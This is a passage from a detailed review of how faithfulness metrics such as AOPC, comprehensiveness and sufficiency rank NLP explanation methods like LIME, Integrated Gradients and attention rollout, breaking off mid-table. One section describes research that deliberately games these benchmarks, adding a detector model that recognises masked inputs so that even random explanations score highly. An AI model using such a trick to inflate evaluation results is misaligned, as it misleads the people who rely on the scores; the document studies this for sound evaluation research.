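On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first classifier but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues tested twelve classifiers and eight explanation methods, and compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

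| Dataset | Classifiers, comprehensiveness | Classifiers, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of classifiers more than the ranking of explanation methods. For a single classifier and text, it can't change the ranking of methods, because it rescales every score in the same way. Small changes appear only in averages, where normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

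Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compared AOPC across classifiers and may need re-evaluation. In one of them, by Hase and colleagues, LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients shrank after Counterfactual Training. The training produced a different classifier with different AOPC limits, so some of the shrinkage may reflect a narrower range of possible scores.

Normalised scores aren't fully comparable across classifiers either, because the score for a random order varies between them. In the example with "great" and "wonderful", averaging over all 24 orders gives a normalised AOPC of 0.33 for the classifier that needs one word of each pair and 0.67 for the one that needs both. A score of 0.5 is therefore better than random for the first classifier but worse than random for the second. Comparing scores across classifiers requires the random score for each classifier as well as the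 two limits.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores of existing classifiers on purpose. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising it. Their method exploits the fact that a complete review looks different from one with words missing:

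1. Choose a classifier and an explanation method, and treat the top 10% of tokens as the explanation.
2. Train a second BERT model, the detector, to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the top tokens, or the text without them. In the last two cases, it must also recognise which label the original text received.
3. If the input is complete, return the original classifier's answer.
4. If it contains only the top tokens, give the original label a probability of 1.
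5. If the top tokens are missing, give the original label a probability of 0.

A user who submits ordinary reviews gets the same predictions and explanations as before. The table shows comprehensiveness before and after adding the detector, on film reviews and the question-answering dataset BoolQ.

| Explanation method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
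| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random tokens scored far higher with the detector than LIME did without it. Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews, because the classifier was already 86% confident when it saw only the top tokens.

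The trick changes the classifier, so it doesn't show that comprehensiveness ranks explanations wrongly for a fixed classifier. With the detector in place, deleting the chosen tokens does collapse the prediction. The result is most damaging for leaderboards that rank classifiers together with their explanations, because a developer could use the trick to get a high score. It also shows how much of the score depends on behaviour that ordinary inputs don't reveal. In Crothers and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training changed that behaviour by accident.

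A test that avoids unfamiliar inputs by using a separate, specially trained model can be gamed in a different way, with explanations made largely from word counts. EVAL-X trains an evaluator on randomly masked texts, then checks whether the evaluator can predict the right label from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues used nothing from the original classifier except its predicted label. They highlighted the words in the review that were most strongly associated with that label in the training data. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate with ten highlighted words and 92.4% accurate with 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews.

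### Searching for the best order

A simpler approach is to keep the classifier unchanged and search for the attribution with the best score. Hase and colleagues had already treated explanation as a search, within a limited computing budget, for the tokens with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who accepts a metric as the measure of quality would use a method such as LIME, which doesn't optimise it.

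They point out that word omission already gets the best possible score on one metric, the rank correlation between a token's score and the effect of deleting it alone, because word omission uses that effect as the token's score. They also use beam search to find the token order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Edin and colleagues later adapted this search to find their limits.

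Zhou and Shah tested the searched order on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, with sentences averaging 19 words. They also trained classifiers on data in which they had planted the words or sentences that determined the label. The last column below shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over six versions of this test.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Decision-flip fraction | Planted words found |
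|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched order | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% | 0.62 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 0.20 |

As expected, the searched order scored best on the metrics it was optimising, but it also scored best on the decision-flip fraction, which it was not optimising. With a beam of 100, the search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.8 for LIME. With a beam of 1, it took 0.4 seconds and still scored better than LIME. Adding noise to the rankings lowered the searched order's scores slightly faster than those of other methods, but it stayed ahead on comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah conclude that there is at most slight overfitting to the model.

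The test with planted words is more informative because the search had no access to the right answer. On this test, the searched order only tied with LIME. It did best when Zhou and Shah added a sentence to the texts of one class only, so deleting it removed the evidence. It did less well when they replaced common words, such as "a" with "the", to signal the label. Deleting "the" doesn't turn it into "a", so the search never tested a text with evidence for the other class.

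Comprehensiveness therefore correctly separated LIME from random order, but optimising it beyond LIME's level did not, on average, help find the planted words. Integrated Gradients also scored well above plain gradients on comprehensiveness, but slightly below them on the planted-word test.

#### Evolution and trained networks

*EvoDropX* (Singh and Ryan, 2026) uses simulated evolution to search for an order in which to remove tokens. It starts with 400 candidate sets of instructions for moving tokens forwards or backwards in the removal order, then combines and mutates the best-scoring candidates over 200 generations. The score is the area between the curves for removing the most important tokens first and the least important first.

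The evolved orders scored highest for all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers. For BERT on IMDB, they scored 0.76, compared with 0.44 for LIME, the best of the six other methods. For DistilBERT on IMDB, the lead was smaller, at 0.68 to 0.55. Each test used 80 texts that the classifier had correctly labelled positive.

All of Singh and Ryan's other measures also involve erasing tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. Their experiments therefore show that the search works, but not that the resulting explanations are better in any other respect. They also didn't compare their search with beam search. By their formula, explaining one 54-token IMDB text takes about 4.3 million classifier runs, although they process many at once. A beam search with B = 5 would need about 15,000.

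Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce scores that optimise insertion and deletion curves, which avoids a new search for every input. They tested this method only on images, where it gave the best result on three of four classifiers and ranked fifth on the other. They prove that the best order of features also gives the best set of n features for every n, provided that the best set of n is always part of the best set of n + 1.

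Møller and colleagues accept that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models. A classifier might respond most strongly to "great" if it can see only one word, but to "not bad" if it can see two, and no single ranking can put both choices first. They argue that their method is still useful as a compromise across sizes, and that anyone who presents a single heatmap already makes the same assumption.

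### What the best score means

On one reading, the order that scores best is by definition the most faithful. Researchers have no direct access to the model's reasons, so they define faithfulness by the effects of removing words. On this reading, methods such as LIME approximate the best order, and a search that finds it solves the problem. This reading works for "dull plot brilliant acting", where each word contributes separately and the order with the highest AOPC is also the order of the true weights.

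When words interact, the best order depends on the metric. In the example where either "great" or "wonderful" adds 0.7 and either "funny" or "clever" adds 0.3, the best order for comprehensiveness starts with "great" and "wonderful", because the 0.7 disappears only when both are removed. The best order for sufficiency starts with one word from each pair, because those two words alone preserve the whole output. Searching for the best order therefore requires first choosing which metric defines faithfulness. Zhou and Shah also observe that any explanation method can serve as a metric, for example by measuring how far other attributions are from LIME's. LIME would then win automatically, so a win is only as meaningful as the metric.

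On the other reading, a metric stops measuring explanation once someone optimises it. Hsia and colleagues think that work to raise a benchmark score should produce real improvements, but their random tokens show that it need not. Singh and Ryan's results illustrate the worry for a fixed classifier. Their evolved orders gave more weight to pronouns and prepositions than another method did. In one film review, the first words removed were "wonderful", "film", "that", "mixes", "and" and "in". Singh and Ryan take this as evidence that the classifier uses the structure of the sentence. But removing "that" and "in" also makes a sentence ungrammatical, and a search will favour such removals if they confuse the classifier. The deletion curve falls steeply whether the classifier uses sentence structure or is merely confused by ungrammatical text.

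The planted-word results support a position between the two. The searched order found as many planted words as LIME, so optimising the metric neither ruined nor improved the explanation. The searched order is most clearly useful as an upper limit for judging other methods, which is how Edin and colleagues use it. Choosing it over LIME as an explanation requires evidence from a test that the search didn't optimise for.

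Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks, such as finding spurious correlations or checking a classifier for unfairness. Such a test would be harder to do well on by searching over deletions. It would measure usefulness, which differs from faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, an unfaithful explanation can still help its users.

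## 2020 to 2026: LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout in the same deletion tests

Few studies have compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout in the same deletion test. In one that did, from 2025, Integrated Gradients scored best, LIME second and rollout last. Other evidence supports rollout's low ranking but is mixed on whether Integrated Gradients outperforms LIME.

### Comparisons before 2025

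In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared explanation methods across several tasks and types of network, and found that gradient-based explanations did best overall. Gradient-based methods can score very differently from one another, so this result doesn't establish how well Integrated Gradients performs. In Zhou and Shah's tests, for example, Integrated Gradients scored far higher than plain gradients on comprehensiveness.

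In *AttCAT* (2022), Qiang, Pan and colleagues proposed a method that multiplies each token's internal vector by its gradient and its attention weight, then sums the results over all layers. Using AOPC and LOdds, they compared it with rollout, raw attention weights and four methods based on gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, and concluded that theirs was the most faithful. They did not test LIME or Integrated Gradients. Later researchers reused their code to compute rollout, so any mistake in it would affect several papers.

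### All three methods on five datasets

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, tested LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and eleven other methods on BERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and AG News. They used all 1,821 test sentences from SST-2 and 5,000 texts from each of the other datasets. For each text, they masked the highest-scored 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the nine drops in the predicted label's probability. They then repeated the test starting from the lowest-scored tokens, where a smaller drop is better.

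| Tokens masked first | Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored (higher is better) | Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| | LIME | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.349 | 0.355 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| | Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.343 |
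| Lowest-scored (lower is better) | Integrated Gradients | 0.150 | 0.026 | 0.130 | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.098 |
| | LIME | 0.173 | 0.076 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.123 | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| | Raw attention | 0.184 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.101 | 0.144 |

Integrated Gradients beats LIME in all ten comparisons, and LIME beats rollout in nine. The three methods rank in the same order on LOdds, with means of −1.66 for Integrated Gradients, −1.43 for LIME and −1.13 for rollout when the highest-scored tokens are deleted first. Raw attention, which doesn't trace attention back through the layers as rollout does, does better than rollout on every dataset except IMDB, in both deletion orders.

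Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, extended the test to DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2 and Yelp. The three methods come out in the same order in seven of the eight new comparisons. The exception is DistilBERT on Yelp with the lowest-scored tokens masked first, where rollout does slightly better than LIME (0.155 against 0.157).

#### Estimating the missing random score

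The main tables of both papers lack a random ordering, so they don't show directly how much of each score random masking would produce. Masking from both ends of the ranking partly makes up for this. If a ranking contains no information, its top 30% and bottom 30% of tokens are both random selections, so masking either should give the same average score. The two scores differ on average by 0.299 for Integrated Gradients, 0.230 for LIME and 0.138 for rollout. The difference is in the right direction for all three methods on all five datasets, so each ranking contains some information about what the classifiers use.

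The same figures give a rough estimate of the random score. If each token contributed separately to the probability, the falls from masking the top 30% and the bottom 70% of a ranking would add up to the fall from masking the whole text. Random order would then score exactly halfway between the two directions. The halfway points average 0.248 for Integrated Gradients, 0.240 for LIME and 0.229 for rollout, which puts the random score at about 0.24.

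Real classifiers don't add up contributions this neatly, so the halfway point can differ from random order's score. In the four-word example, the halfway point is 0.333, but random order scores 0.287. If 0.24 is about right for random order, Integrated Gradients beats it by 0.16, LIME by 0.12 and rollout by 0.06, and the methods differ more than they appear to from their raw scores. On Yelp, the halfway points for Integrated Gradients, LIME and raw attention lie between 0.25 and 0.27. Rollout scored 0.260 there, so it may have done no better than random order.

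#### Film reviews

Rollout comes first only on IMDB, with 0.354 against 0.350 for Integrated Gradients and 0.347 for LIME. This is effectively a tie, because if the scores of individual reviews typically vary by about 0.3, an average over 5,000 reviews is uncertain by about 0.004. The papers give no better estimate, since they test statistical significance only for their own new methods against the best existing one.

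Masking the lowest-ranked words first separates the methods clearly. The loss is 0.026 for Integrated Gradients, 0.076 for LIME and 0.123 for rollout. A long review usually contains several words of praise or blame. If a ranking puts only some of them near the top, masking from the top may still lower the prediction quickly, but masking from the bottom reveals the ones ranked too low. Integrated Gradients must have ranked nearly all the words the classifier needed near the top, since masking the rest made little difference.

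Rollout's lack of negative scores probably doesn't cause this pattern. On IMDB, rollout does badly when the bottom-ranked words are deleted first, which is where signs should matter least. In the four-word example, ignoring the signs of the contributions worsens the score by only 0.007 to 0.033 in that direction. When the top-ranked words are deleted first, it lowers the AOPC by 0.058 to 0.173, depending on how the tester breaks the tie.

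Azarkhalili and colleagues write that raw attention and rollout perform significantly worse on longer inputs, but their table doesn't support this for rollout. When the highest-scored tokens were masked first, rollout's score was higher on IMDB than on the other four datasets.

### How far to trust the table

The 2025 and 2026 papers share two authors and report identical figures, to the last decimal place and in both directions, for all eleven methods that both use as baselines. For BERT, they therefore provide one measurement rather than two independent ones.

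Each paper also proposes a new method and compares it with the older ones. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's 2025 method combines attention weights with their gradients in a version of Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow. The 2026 method feeds similar numbers into PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. *PR-XAI* lists its method's IMDB score of 0.380 as the best in a comparison that omits the 2025 method, which had scored 0.498 on the same dataset.

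Researchers who want their new method to win can distort the ranking of the older methods by neglecting those that need more careful setup, even though they have no obvious reason to favour Integrated Gradients over LIME or rollout. Rollout has almost nothing to adjust, but LIME needs enough altered copies of each text, and Integrated Gradients needs a suitable reference input. Azarkhalili and colleagues set aside 10% of each test set and used a search program to choose settings for LIME and Integrated Gradients. They don't report the number of copies or the reference input they used, though both settings made a large difference in the tests with planted shortcuts.

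The running times suggest that LIME used few perturbed copies of each sentence. On SST-2, LIME took 3.1 seconds per sentence and Integrated Gradients took 4.5. Each step of Integrated Gradients computes a gradient, which takes roughly as long as three plain runs of the classifier. Even if Integrated Gradients used 300 steps, the top of its usual range, LIME would have had time for only about 600 copies, compared with the default of 5,000 in its own software. This estimate assumes that the two programs used the hardware equally well, but a difference in efficiency alone would not easily explain so large a gap.

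The two papers also don't say whether the testers dropped the special tokens, CLS and the separator at the end of the text, before ranking the words by rollout score. If these tokens stayed in, they could have made up the entire first 10% of an average SST-2 sentence, which is about two tokens. Rollout's deletion-test score would then partly reflect how masking CLS affects BERT.

Some of the printed figures are also doubtful. In the 2025 paper, attention flow's AOPC on Amazon is 0.388 whichever end the masking starts from, and its LOdds doesn't change either, which is probably a copying error. Another table gives the classifiers' F1 scores on the masked texts, where a lower score means that the masked words mattered more. On average, Integrated Gradients again does best (0.63), followed by LIME (0.65) and rollout (0.73). But on AG News, rollout has the lowest F1 of the three, 0.61 against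 0.67 for both others, although it has by far the worst AOPC.

F1 changes only when a label changes, so it need not agree with AOPC. But in this table, raw attention and a method based on attention gradients have identical F1 scores in 19 of the 20 columns, even though their AOPCs differ on every dataset. It would therefore be risky to base any argument on these F1 scores, including one in rollout's favour.

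All of these results also come from one removal operator, the mask token, on classifiers that were not specially trained to handle it. Basu and Chakraborty found that changing the operator can reverse the order of two attributions, and nobody has repeated the comparison of LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout with a second operator.

### Rollout on three encoder models

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, separately tested rollout, but not LIME or Integrated Gradients, on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They used the same five datasets, with up to 2,000 texts from each, and removed 10% to 90% of the tokens from either end of the ranking. They report the area under the resulting AOPC values, which is a different scale from Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's, so their figures can safely be compared only within their own tables. The table gives rollout's scores.

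| Model | Tokens removed first | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Highest-scored | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.282 | 0.327 | 0.300 |
| BERT | Lowest-scored | 0.373 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.184 |
| DistilBERT | Highest-scored | 0.322 | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.307 | 0.316 |
| DistilBERT | Lowest-scored | 0.328 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.181 | 0.141 |
| RoBERTa | Highest-scored | 0.195 | 0.274 | 0.153 | 0.188 | 0.181 |
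| RoBERTa | Lowest-scored | 0.443 | 0.184 | 0.197 | 0.303 | 0.224 |

In six of the 15 cases, removing the tokens that rollout ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Four of the six are on RoBERTa, and the other two are on SST-2. A random ranking would score about the same from both ends, so rollout's order was worse than random in these cases. The largest reversal is on SST-2 with RoBERTa, at 0.195 against 0.443.

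Azarkhalili and colleagues found no such reversal with their own RoBERTa classifier for SST-2. Rollout scored 0.318 when deletion started from the top of its ranking and 0.236 when it started from the bottom. Both groups took their rollout code from Qiang and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from the trained classifiers or from details such as the treatment of special tokens. A rollout score from one RoBERTa classifier is therefore weak evidence of how rollout will score on another.

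Raw attention beat rollout in ten of the 15 cases when the highest-scored tokens were removed first. Rollout won the other five, three of them on IMDB, where it led by 0.004 on BERT, 0.059 on DistilBERT and 0.002 on RoBERTa. The other two were on AG News, with BERT (0.300 against 0.268) and DistilBERT (0.316 against 0.218). Rollout had also led raw attention on IMDB in the 2025 table. This is weak evidence that tracing attention back through the layers helps with long texts, because two of the three IMDB margins here are tiny and AG News items are short. Rollout lost to the method from *AttCAT*, which uses gradients as well as attention, in 14 of the 15 cases.

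Han and colleagues also compared each method's rankings for two different classes. Rollout's rank correlation between the classes was 1.00 on every dataset for all three models, because its formula doesn't use the class.

The lead of Han and colleagues' own method, Contrast-CAT, is harder to interpret. Contrast-CAT compares the classifier's internal vectors for a text with those for up to 30 texts that it assigns to other classes, producing one attribution for each comparison. It then runs a deletion test on these attributions and averages only the best-scoring ones. On the four sentiment datasets with BERT, its average score was 0.556 without this selection and 0.696 with it, while the best existing method averaged 0.534. Most of the lead therefore came from selecting attributions with the kind of test that Han and colleagues then used to evaluate the method.

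One of the methods that Contrast-CAT beat may have had its ranking reversed. On SST-2, attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored 0.109 when the top-ranked tokens were deleted first and 0.681 when the bottom-ranked tokens were. Reversing the ranking would swap these scores and put the method above Contrast-CAT's 0.654. This has no direct bearing on rollout, but it shows how easily a baseline can look worse than it is when nobody investigates a strange result.

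### Why rollout tends to trail

Rollout ignores both the direction of a word's effect and the value vectors. Raw attention ignores them too but usually scores higher, so the way rollout combines the layers must also lower its score.

The 2025 and 2026 papers include two other ways of combining BERT's attention weights without gradients. One is a version of attention flow, and the other uses PageRank, which scores a token by how often a random walk along the attention weights would visit it. The table gives AOPC with the highest-scored tokens masked first.

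| Scores based on attention alone | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.298 |
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.343 |
| Attention flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| PageRank | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

All four start from the same attention weights, but PageRank's mean is 0.081 higher than rollout's and also higher than LIME's 0.355. The attention weights therefore contain more information about the prediction than rollout extracts from them. The researchers who ran the test also designed the PageRank version and this version of attention flow, so these results should be read with the usual caution.

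Qiang and colleagues offer an explanation. In some of the deeper layers, attention is almost uniform, and multiplying by these layers cancels out the differences that built up earlier. Rollout's formula shows how this would happen. Suppose that in each of the last m layers every token attends equally to every other token and itself. Then

final score = (1/2ᵐ) × (CLS's score for the word before those layers) + (1 − 1/2ᵐ) × (the average of all tokens' scores for the word)

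With three uniform layers, only an eighth of the final score comes from information already in the CLS token, which the classifier uses. The other seven eighths measure how widely the word's information had spread through the text, rather than how much of it had reached CLS.

Take a text of ten tokens. Before the three uniform layers, CLS has a score of 0.40 for "brilliant" and 0.10 for "the". Averaged over all ten tokens, the scores are 0.10 for "brilliant" and 0.15 for "the", because many tokens attend to "the". The final scores are

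brilliant: 0.125 × 0.40 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.138

the: 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.15 = 0.144

The word that had four times the weight of "the" now scores slightly below it. A deletion test would therefore remove "the" first, and the probability would barely change. This is consistent with Kancharla's observation that rollout put much of its weight on stopwords and punctuation in DistilBERT.

Rollout gives the residual connection and attention equal shares, which may add to the problem. Qiang and colleagues cite a finding that information in BERT flows through the residual connections about three times as often as through attention. If the residual connection got three quarters and attention one quarter, CLS would keep (3/4)³, or 42%, of its earlier scores after three uniform layers. With the same starting scores, "brilliant" would finish at 0.227 and "the" at 0.129.

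This argument is based on the formula, and none of these papers tests it by changing the residual share and repeating the deletion test. The table above also gives some reason to doubt it, because the attention flow and PageRank versions do well without representing the residual connection. But they don't multiply the layers together as rollout does, so uniform layers may harm their results less.

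### Abusive posts in English and Hinglish

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared LIME and Integrated Gradients with last-layer attention and with gradients multiplied by the input. They used RoBERTa to classify English posts from the HateXplain dataset. They used XLM-R, a related multilingual model, to classify posts from the BullySent dataset, which are in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

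They measured plausibility by comparing each method's top words with those annotators had marked. To measure faithfulness, they removed the selected words and recorded how much the classifier's confidence fell, which they call the prediction drop. They selected either a fixed number of top words or every word with a score above a threshold.

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with annotators (F1, top words) | Prediction drop, top words | Prediction drop, threshold |
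|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| HateXplain | Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| HateXplain | Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| BullySent | LIME | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| BullySent | Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| BullySent | Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
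| BullySent | Attention | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On BullySent, LIME matched the annotators about twice as well as any other method, but with a threshold its prediction drop was little more than half that of Integrated Gradients. On HateXplain, attention gave the most plausible explanations and Integrated Gradients gave the most faithful ones.

In Qureshi and colleagues' tests, LIME's prediction drops were low on HateXplain. On BullySent, LIME tied with Integrated Gradients when they removed a fixed number of words, and it beat attention under both selection rules, yet they describe its drops as low on both datasets. They also write in their appendix that attention had the best overlap with annotators on both datasets, but in their main table LIME has the best overlap on BullySent.

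The drops are hard to compare across methods because each row of the table appears to describe a different classifier. Qureshi and colleagues trained classifiers to make their explanations match the words annotators marked, using one explanation method at a time. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but Crothers and colleagues found that training can change how strongly a classifier reacts to missing words without much change in accuracy. A classifier trained to make its Integrated Gradients scores match the marked words may have come to rely on those words more, which would raise the drop.

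The selection rules also treated the methods differently. The fixed number of words removed went up to ten for LIME and 25 for the other methods, and removing fewer words usually causes a smaller drop. A threshold can remove more of the text for methods with flatter scores. After the scores are scaled to add up to 1, an attribution that spreads its weight evenly can have many words above a low threshold, while one that concentrates on two words has only those two. This may partly explain why the drop for Integrated Gradients on BullySent doubled from 0.41 to 0.82 between the two rules.

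Finally, LIME used only 128 altered copies of each post. Integrated Gradients used only 15 steps from a zero embedding, slightly below the usual range of 20 to 300.

### Why LIME can lose a test that resembles its own method

LIME scores words by deleting them and measuring how the classifier's output changes, so it should do well in deletion tests, which use the same procedure. It did well in several of the studies described earlier. The table lists their results for LIME and Integrated Gradients alongside the newer ones. The measures differ between rows, so only the order within each row is meaningful.

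| Study | Texts | Measure | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Five datasets, standard BERT | Comprehensiveness | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Zhou and Shah | Sentiment sentences | Comprehensiveness | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Hsia and colleagues | Film reviews, unaltered classifier | Comprehensiveness | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Azarkhalili and Libbrecht | Five datasets, BERT | AOPC, 10% to 90% masked | 0.36 | 0.40 |
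| Qureshi and colleagues | HateXplain | Prediction drop, top words | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Too few copies would explain much of this split. The earlier rough calculation gave each LIME coefficient a standard error of about 0.008 with 5,000 copies. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so it would be about 0.05 with the 128 copies that Qureshi and colleagues used. In a 19-token sentence whose words together lower the probability by 0.45, the average effect of a word is 0.024. LIME would still find one or two very strong words, but noise would determine most of the remaining order. Integrated Gradients doesn't sample randomly, so it doesn't have this problem.

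The two kinds of measure also test different parts of the ranking. ERASER's comprehensiveness depends mainly on the few strongest words, while an average over 10% to 90% gives equal weight to the order of the middle-ranked words, where a noisy version of LIME is weakest. The longer test is also less sensitive when 90% of the tokens are masked, because any two rankings then share at least 80% of the masked tokens and their scores can't differ much.

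LIME's score could drop further if LIME and the test remove words in different ways. Hase and colleagues used attention masking both in LIME and in their test, and LIME's lead there was the largest of the three. Azarkhalili and colleagues masked tokens in the test but don't report how LIME removed them from its copies of the text. If LIME replaced words with padding or deleted them, it measured the effects of a different change from the one tested.

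LIME may also have been set to score only a limited number of words in the 2025 test, which would leave the remaining words tied. Those ties matter little when a test deletes only the top few words, but they matter a great deal when it deletes 90% of the text. The published settings don't show whether LIME was limited in this way.

Repeating that test with 5,000 copies, mask tokens in LIME's copies and no limit on the number of words would show how much of Integrated Gradients' lead remains. Until someone does this, its lead over LIME is best read as a result for versions of both methods that use little compute. Rollout's last place is less likely to depend on such choices because it has so few settings.

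## From 2023: The same tests on generative language models

The classifiers in the last comparison were all encoders with a small classifying layer on top. Many people now classify text by asking a generative model for the label instead, as Basu and Chakraborty did in ICE. Deletion tests work on these models too, but the tester has more to decide. Rollout has a new problem, and LIME needs much more compute.

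### What to track and what to delete

A generative model writes one token at a time, giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used versions of Llama and Mistral as sentiment classifiers. They instructed the models to answer only "Positive" or "Negative", then showed them a review. A deletion curve for these models can plot the probability of the word "Positive".

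Unlike BERT's class probabilities, the probabilities of the two label words may not add up to 1. If deletions damage the review badly, the model may start a different reply, such as a request for the full text. That lowers the probability of "Positive" without making "Negative" more likely. Huang and Chan reduced this risk for Llama by ending the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which kept its answers in the required format.

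For an answer of several tokens, the tester multiplies the tokens' probabilities, each calculated with the earlier tokens in place. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.4. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so testers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

The prompt also contains instructions, and deleting "Negative" from them changes the task without changing the evidence about the film. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, therefore removed tokens only from the review, or from the paragraph containing the answer to a question.

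In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026; not the Nguyen of the 2018 crowdsourcing study) proposes that researchers settle five things in advance: the quantity to explain, the output it belongs to, the way the model generates text, the tokens that can receive scores, and what stays fixed. A deletion test should then remove only tokens that can receive scores and re-score the original answer. If the model writes a new answer after each deletion, the curve compares different outputs.

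In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it predicts "noir", its input also includes the words it has already generated, "Le chien est", which help predict it. An attribution over the whole input can assign most of the importance to those words. To find which English word led to "noir", one has to hold the French words fixed and score only the prompt, and "black" then ranks first.

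The choice of which tokens to hold fixed and which output to explain can change the results. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a small language model, as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, by absolute size, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated with the old one at only 0.63. Even explaining a token's probability instead of its logarithm changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.47), although the logarithm always rises when the probability does.

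The Integrated Gradients rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. These figures come from the version in which the model's own words could receive scores, so part of the success may come from finding those words rather than the important parts of the question. The figures also don't measure how large the advantage over random rankings was, and Nguyen tested neither LIME nor rollout.

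The same experiments give reason to rely less on the completeness check. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path from the reference input. With 200 steps, the typical mismatch between the sum of the scores and the change in output was still 47%. Keeping the selection fixed reduced it to 17%. The size of the mismatch was only weakly related to how well a ranking did in the deletion test, so a failed check is not enough reason to discard a ranking from such a model.

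### Rollout under causal attention

In a generative model, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The last position predicts the next token, and its row in the rollout table replaces the CLS row.

Suppose the text is "A brilliant film" and every layer has the attention table

A = [[1, 0, 0], [0.5, 0.5, 0], [0.2, 0.6, 0.2]]

The last token pays most attention to "brilliant", as one would hope. Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

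Ã = [[1, 0, 0], [0.25, 0.75, 0], [0.1, 0.3, 0.6]]

Multiplying this table by itself once per layer gives these rollout scores for the last position:

| Layers | A | brilliant | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
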